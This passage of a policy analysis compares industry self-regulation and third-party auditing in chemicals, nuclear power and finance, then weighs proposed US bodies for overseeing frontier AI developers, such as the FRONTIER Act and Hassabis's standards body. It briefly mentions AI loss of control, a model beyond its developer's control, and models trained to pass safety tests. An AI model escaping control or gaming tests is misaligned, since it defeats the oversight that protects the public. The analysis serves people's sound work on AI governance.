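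The chemical industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so its trade association could have truthfully announced great progress under Responsible Care. But members were improving no faster than they had before the program, while non-members had sped up. King and Lenox suggest that non-members may have sped up because the program drew public attention to them. Similarly, a drop in an AI developer's reported safety failures after it adopts a framework doesn't by itself show that the framework worked, because the developer's models might have improved anyway.

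A later, more critical study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. That was a large difference, since the average plant was cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year.

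Responsible Care did better on accidents. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that the same two economists found fewer workplace accidents among members than non-members over the same years. An explosion damages a company's own plant and injures its staff, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbors. If that explains the difference, a voluntary AI program would work better against dangers that mainly threaten the developer, such as the theft of its models, than against harm to strangers.

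### Adding outside certification

The chemical association gradually added checks to the program. In 1996 it introduced reviews by other companies in the industry, but the reviewers did not audit members or identify violations. Two years later the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organization, asked facilities for information that the program required them to share. Only 25 percent were willing and able to provide it.

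In 2002 the association approved a stricter system, which from 2005 required every member to obtain certification from an independent third party and renew it every three years. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had directly helped the program.

Third-party certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Neither result rules out a small benefit, and the 2014 paper by Li and colleagues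 cited earlier work that found an improvement in emissions.

The certifiers examined companies' management practices, so a company with the right procedures could presumably pass while still polluting. In Gujarat, the re-checks measured the pollution itself, and a regulator could act on the auditors' reports. The two programs differed in many other ways, but this contrast is a warning for Illinois, where auditors will check developers against the developers' own frameworks.

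The American Chemistry Council, a chemical industry association, still relies on outside audits. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo these audits and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6 percent since 2017. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of that reduction the Responsible Care program caused.

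Researchers could not repeat these studies on AI companies today because AI developers publish no standard count of dangerous incidents. King and Lenox warned that an investigation like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries, because it depended on years of public data about individual factories. A voluntary AI program might improve its members and still miss the developers with the weakest safeguards. Heavily polluting chemical companies tended to join Responsible Care, perhaps for protection, but xAI and the leading Chinese developers have stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum.

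### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. INPO inspects its members' plants using teams that include experienced staff from other operators. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

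The evidence for that judgment is weaker than the evidence for the findings about Gujarat or Responsible Care. Every US nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so researchers have no non-members for comparison. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also supervising the same plants, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the industry's own inspections.

The book's title refers to the operators' shared fate, since an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. But a shared fate can't fully explain INPO's success, because chemical companies had one too, as Bhopal showed, and Responsible Care still disappointed. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that a shared reputation can weaken self-regulation, because when one company's failure hurts the whole industry,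 each company can leave the effort to others. A trade association may also find it cheaper to improve the industry's image than its conduct.

The clearest difference was the regulator. In the roughly two decades to 2000, INPO gave its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only twice. The commission then inspected, and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The small number of referrals suggests that operators usually responded to INPO before it needed to involve the government.

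King and Lenox note that INPO had other advantages. It dealt with fewer companies than the chemical association did, and government regulation limited competition between them. An operator therefore lost little by showing another how to avoid an accident. AI developers are also few, but they compete intensely. Anthropic already redacts evidence from METR's reports that might help its competitors, and it would have even more reason to hide information from inspectors who came from OpenAI and Google.

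The leading AI companies share a reputation to some extent, and four nonprofits have sued five of them together. But a developer might gain customers if an accident forced a rival to withdraw a model, so the companies' interests are less closely tied than those of nuclear operators.

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders". These could be government agencies, independent certifiers, or journalists and campaign groups that publicize a company's record. King later added that successful programs have a forum where members can discuss and change the rules. The AI industry needs such a forum more than most, because new models can make a safety test obsolete within months.

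Nuclear regulators also have an easier product to control. A reactor stays in one place, its design changes slowly, and a regulator that finds a fault can order the operator to turn it off. The nearest equivalent for AI is the European Commission's power to restrict the sale of a model, but this would not affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### Financial audit in the United States

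INPO both sets expectations for plants and inspects them, while US financial audit divides such jobs among separate bodies. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit, writes the main accounting rules for public companies. Private firms audit the companies' accounts against those rules. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after large accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, created another nonprofit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to supervise the auditors. The board decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects samples of their work, investigates them and can fine them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees the board.

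Under this system, a company cannot define profit for itself and then hire someone to confirm that it made a profit. AI developers in the United States still write the safety rules that auditors will use, whereas the EU's code of practice partly separates these jobs.

Financial audit still has its original conflict of interest, because companies choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that in 2002 three former SEC chairmen supported a rule that would have forced companies to change auditors periodically, but that the final reform did not include it. Later rules restricted the other services that an auditor can sell to the same client. Audit firms then had less to lose by displeasing a client, but they could still lose the audit itself.

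Credit ratings have a similar weakness, because borrowers often pay the agencies that judge how likely they are to repay. Strobl and Xia (2011), whose work Duflo and colleagues describe, compared ratings of the same companies from an agency that borrowers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal monitoring team made more accurate judgments than the team that dealt with clients, so the agency apparently knew enough to produce better ratings than it sold. They also found that gaps between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

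In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the rating agencies to charge in advance, which made it harder for a borrower to withhold payment over an unfavorable rating. But the borrower could still take its next bond to a different agency. The Gujarat experiment assigned auditors, so the firms being audited could not choose their own.

The desire for a good reputation can help keep auditors honest, because investors have little use for an auditor they don't trust. Duflo and colleagues expect this incentive to be stronger in finance than in Gujarat, since a few large, well-known firms do much of the work and have reputations to protect. But they conclude from US experience that reputation is not enough without a regulator. METR has probably improved its reputation by publicly criticizing Anthropic, but if AI audits become profitable, developers may prefer auditors who criticize them less.

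Bazerman and colleagues argued in 1997 and 2002 that psychological pressure makes it impossible for accountants to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's affairs, even if they mean to be honest. Duflo and colleagues' results suggest that different incentives can at least reduce such bias. Someone who inspects the auditors can also check for bias.

Most of what a financial auditor checks has a settled meaning. The auditor can ask a bank how much money a company has on deposit and compare the answer with the accounts. An AI evaluator has no third party with a comparable record of whether a model would deceive its developer. A financial audit also covers a past year, while an AI evaluator has to judge what a model may do in the future. The developer may replace the model before the evaluator's report appears.

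## Proposed enforcement bodies for AI developers

In older industries, outside checks worked best when a regulator could act on what inspectors found. Four proposals would give the United States at least part of such a system for AI. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would license private inspectors. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), by Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body funded mostly by the industry. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would put evaluators inside labs and let the government block risky training. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for mandatory independent tests and government power to block dangerous releases.

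| | FRONTIER Act | Hassabis's standards body | Amodei's November outline | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Bill in the House | Essay | Outline for a law | Company policy proposal |
| Standard | Federal minimum requirements, and benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Tests that the body writes, at first in consultation with labs | Required risk assessments and tests | Tests for four catastrophic risks |
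| Access | Records, staff and systems | The model, up to 30 days before release | Similar to an employee's | Enough for independent tests |
| Independent check | A licensed verifier that the developer hires | A federally supervised body | Embedded evaluators and outside testers | Qualified outside testers |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | None at first, later exclusion from the US market | The government can block risky training | The government can block or withdraw a model |
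| Coverage | Three tiers, by computing power, revenue and spending | Any model that reaches set benchmark scores | Frontier developers | Developers above set levels of computing power and of revenue or research spending |

Suppose that seven days before a launch, a developer's own test shows that its model can help someone with little training make a biological weapon, and that this help is not publicly available. The company can postpone the launch, add safeguards or go ahead anyway.

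### Licensed private verifiers

The idea behind the FRONTIER Act dates from 2019, when Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield published *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. Under their plan, a government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every AI developer would have to buy supervision from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government could withdraw the license of any that failed.

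Licensing verifiers outside government responds to the objection that officials know too little about AI to regulate it. Fathom, an organization that supports the bill, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes too quickly for lawmakers to write perfect rules. The Foundation for American Innovation likewise wants to use the expertise and greater capacity of specialists outside government. But before licensing a verifier, officials would still need to know whether its methods worked.

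The bill's lightest duties would apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody got hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified.

A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire a compliance auditor every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a federal license. The IVO would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough, including those for models it used only internally.

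These tests would reach a growing company sooner than California's revenue threshold does. But a startup that had spent $10 billion on AI and earned nothing would have only the lightest duties. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods let a company train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover that model.

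Passing an audit proves little if the standard requires almost nothing, as the disputes over companies' own frameworks showed. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem, because the department would set minimum requirements for frameworks and the IVO would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate. However, the bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $3 billion in benefits but had a 1 percent chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. The expected loss would be $2 billion, so the model would pass, even if a $10 million safeguard could have halved the danger. The result would also depend heavily on estimates of the benefits, and developers have an obvious reason to estimate them generously.

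Since developers would hire their own IVOs, they could also look for lenient ones. To discourage leniency, the department would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Yet the bill would shield them from almost all lawsuits after a catastrophe, because a victim would have to prove willful misconduct.

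### A week under the FRONTIER Act

In the hypothetical case, the developer would not have to tell the government about its test result immediately. A dangerous ability is not a critical safety incident unless something else happens, such as theft of the model, loss of control or actual harm. The developer would have to publish its risk assessment, but not until launch day. The IVO could request the result at any time, and a competent IVO would probably arrange to see such results as they came in.

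Suppose the IVO learns of the result on the first day and decides on the second that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must then refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, by the fifth day. The Secretary could suspend the launch, without a prior hearing if the danger were too urgent to wait for one. The order would take effect when the developer received it, possibly two days before the planned launch.

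The process would be much slower if the IVO found the safeguards inadequate but did not consider the danger imminent. The IVO would have seven days to file a special report and the developer another seven to reply, and the developer could launch in the meantime. The bill does not expressly require developers to carry out an IVO's recommendations, although the department could require it by regulation. A launch that broke the developer's own framework could still lead to a fine of up to $1 million a day.

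Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $10 million is about 7 percent of a day's revenue. If a 30-day delay cost the company 1 percent of its revenue over that period, it would lose about $41 million by obeying and risk $300 million in fines by disobeying. If the delay cost 10 percent, obeying would cost about $411 million, more than the maximum fines, so the threat of prison would become the stronger deterrent.

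### Limits on an emergency power

Officials could abuse a power like this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing undefined national security concerns, ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest frontier models. A government could use such orders to punish a company it disliked or to gain an advantage in a contract dispute.

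The FRONTIER Act would restrict this discretion. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order with evidence. No federal official, including the president, could use another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

But the Secretary, or someone the Secretary chose, would also decide the outcome of that hearing. Courts could hear constitutional claims against the law but could not otherwise review a provisional order until a final order had replaced it. A company could therefore lose 45 days of sales without a judge reviewing the order. An official who cited a different national security concern, as the department did in June, might avoid the bill's limits entirely.

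The bill would also override state rules on safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could opt in to enforce the federal rules, and general laws such as California's nuisance law would remain. As written, the ban on state rules has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, so they might be subject to neither set of rules for much of that year. The IVO requirement could take effect even later. If the department took the full 180 days to write licensing rules and then licensed a verifier immediately, the largest developers would have about 18 months from enactment to hire one.

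Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July. Its sponsors include Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Others in the industry had objected to the audits and data-sharing requirements in a June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

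Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more receptive to AI legislation, though the White House may resist.

### A standards body funded by the industry

Hassabis modeled the standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices US stockbrokers and can fine them or bar them from the business. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, which means that the industry runs and pays for it under government supervision, in this case by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

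The AI version would have independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. It would use a regularly updated set of benchmarks to decide which models counted as frontier models, then test those models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and deception. Labs would help design the tests at first, but the body would later write secret ones so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

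In the hypothetical case, the body might already know about the dangerous ability, because labs would share models for review up to 30 days before release. While the system was voluntary, the developer could ignore the warning and launch without legal penalty. Once it became compulsory, a model would have to pass review before its developer could offer it in the United States, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the developer could launch unless the Secretary stopped it.

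A test shortly before release would come too late to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face attack, and a developer could keep using a model internally after it failed the test. Hassabis suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs. That would address the competitive problem more directly than an audit, because each company would know that its rivals were slowing down too. Competitors who agreed to delay their products would probably need protection from antitrust law.

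The proposal attracted unusually broad support, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported praise from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. But approval from the companies the body would regulate can also be a warning sign. They would provide most of its money, employ many of the people qualified to work there and help write its first tests. Independent board members and federal supervisors would help only if they could overrule the companies.

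In a related offer to G7 leaders in June, AI executives proposed sharing some oversight duties through a common system for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended adding governments and civil society groups to the process and making the results binding.

Hassabis wanted the US body operating within months, ideally by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A voluntary scheme could meet that timeline, but keeping a model off the US market would require a government with legal authority to do so.

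### Evaluators inside labs

Amodei's outline has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian governments might then build advanced AI first.

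An evaluator with employee-like access could learn of the dangerous test result the same day, without waiting for a formal report. The evaluator might also have noticed the ability emerging weeks earlier. A government with power over training could then intervene before the company had a finished model to launch. If the evaluator could not go straight to an official, or the official had to follow a long procedure, less of the seven days would remain for a decision.

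An earlier version of Amodei's plan compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners. In *...Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) argued that bank examiners have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. The November outline partly addresses this criticism by combining evaluators with government power. Karpf also doubted that the AI industry could be relied on to restrain itself, and noted that Amodei's concern about the technology had not delayed Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

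Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry controls its regulator or shapes the rules to suit itself. Strict rules may protect large companies from new competitors, because large companies can more easily afford audits and lawyers.

Sacks's charge gained some support on December 7, when Amodei said Anthropic's team had turned the company's framework into federal legislative text. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), some congressional offices had asked for the work, but the team went beyond its intended task. Amodei had not read the text and described it as less than a formal bill.

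The proposals themselves give less support to the charge. A rule that makes a company wait before using its strongest model would heavily burden a leading lab such as Anthropic, and the June framework exempts most small developers. Anthropic could still benefit from influencing definitions and thresholds, where a small change in wording can matter most. Congress could reduce that danger by publishing the companies' drafts and having people without a stake in AI firms write the final text.

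### Mandatory tests with the power to stop a release

Anthropic's June framework would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026). It would therefore cover a startup that spends enough on research but has no sales, while the FRONTIER Act's stricter duties would not. Qualified outsiders would test the models for risks involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and AI-accelerated research.

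The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei compared this system to aircraft inspections by the Federal Aviation Administration. A model would have to pass testing before release, and an agency could block or withdraw one that posed an unacceptable risk. In the hypothetical case, the developer's launch date would matter much less, because the agency could order the company to withdraw a model it launched without passing.

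The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a blueprint that requires tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, but gives the center no power to block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could launch anyway. For example, if the deadline fell on launch day and CAISI needed ten more days to confirm a result, the developer could release a model that both it and the government suspected was dangerous.

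The institute also questions the need for a new industry of private assessors when there are only about five frontier labs. A government team might be faster and more independent. The small number of labs is a problem for regulatory markets too, because a verifier that displeased one client could lose a large part of its income. But a government team would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and it would need enough people to keep up with every release.

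An agency that must approve every release may also become too cautious, since people will blame it for a disaster but may never notice the benefits lost when it delays a model. Short deadlines reduce that loss. But if a company can release its model whenever the agency misses a deadline, the company has a reason to submit incomplete evidence or answer questions slowly. A law could instead pause the deadline until the developer supplies everything the testers need.

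In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies. They also wanted states to remain free to add stricter rules. Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles in October that were not a bill but included a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

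### Open-weight and foreign models

Hassabis intends the standards body to cover foreign and open-weight models as well as American commercial ones. In *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, ITPro asks why international companies would submit to US approval. Access to American customers gives a company that sells a service good reason to submit, but it matters much less to a developer that posts a free model online, especially if the developer has no property in the United States.

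The FRONTIER Act also applies to foreign commerce, and an emergency order would normally cover modified versions of a dangerous model. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them, so it would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded a copy.

Governments could instead act through the companies that supply computing power. A large training run is difficult to hide because it needs so many chips. A chip that performed 400 trillion useful operations a second would take nearly 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, so a developer would need about 100,000 such chips to finish in a month. A government could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent that much computing power, report suspicious training runs and cut off a developer that defied an order. It could also restrict chip sales, and Amodei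 wants the United States to keep its existing export controls on China.

Enforcing rules through access to computing power works much better for training models than for their use, because running a finished model may take only a few chips. A developer could also rent computing power in a country without such rules or build its own supply. Cloud companies could check their own machines for known dangerous models, but extensive checks would expose the private work of many harmless customers.

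Procurement rules would be easier to enforce. The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) that the Republican chairs of two House committees had recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A ban would give companies that want government business a reason to use other models, but the threat of losing a federal contract would not deter a criminal with a private copy.

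### Agreements between countries

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks of AI very small would probably require slowing development for many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development first, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei has more confidence in domestic precautions but also wants cooperation with China. He welcomed the White House's steps toward a joint hotline for reporting incidents.

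A hotline could help two governments respond to an accident, but it would not let either one check the other's labs. The countries also disagree about who should lead. China has called for a global AI organization open to every country, while Hassabis wants the United States to set up its own standards body first and then persuade others to join.

Britain has proposed starting with shared principles. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026). The G20 includes China, so the plan has a wider reach than a G7 agreement. But principles would not stop the hypothetical launch unless each government passed a law backed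 by inspectors and penalties.

Hungary has suggested putting EU teams inside AI labs. The teams could learn about a dangerous result much sooner than officials who had to request documents. The EU can already fine a company or restrict its model. The teams would still need the developer to have an office in Europe, or an agreement with the country where the lab is.

### Protecting people when controls fail

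Societal resilience means reducing the harm a dangerous model can do, for example through better computer security or faster detection of disease outbreaks. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call it the most neglected defense against AI risks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). Resilience has a large advantage over controlling developers, because a well-protected hospital is safer whether an attacker uses ChatGPT, a Chinese open-weight model or no AI at all. The recent AI-assisted attacks reported in Britain exploited familiar weaknesses, so spending on ordinary security may prevent more such attacks than another audit would.

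That argument is weaker for biological weapons, where an effective defense may take months to produce and distribute. Resilience also gives nobody the power to stop a developer from running a reckless test. Resilience would be a poor replacement for inspecting the few companies building the most powerful models, but inspections will not protect anyone from a model that is already beyond its developer's control.

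### What no current proposal reaches

None of the proposed bodies could recall an open-weight model from private computers. A developer abroad could also escape enforcement if it did not need American customers, cloud services or chips and its own government chose not to act.

The four US designs would also do little about a dangerous person who moves from one chatbot to another, because they focus on catastrophic risks and how companies build and release models. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires companies to report to the police within 24 hours when a critical safety incident puts lives in imminent danger, but a user who describes plans for a shooting would not trigger that duty. OpenAI could have complied with the bill and still banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account without telling the police or another AI company.
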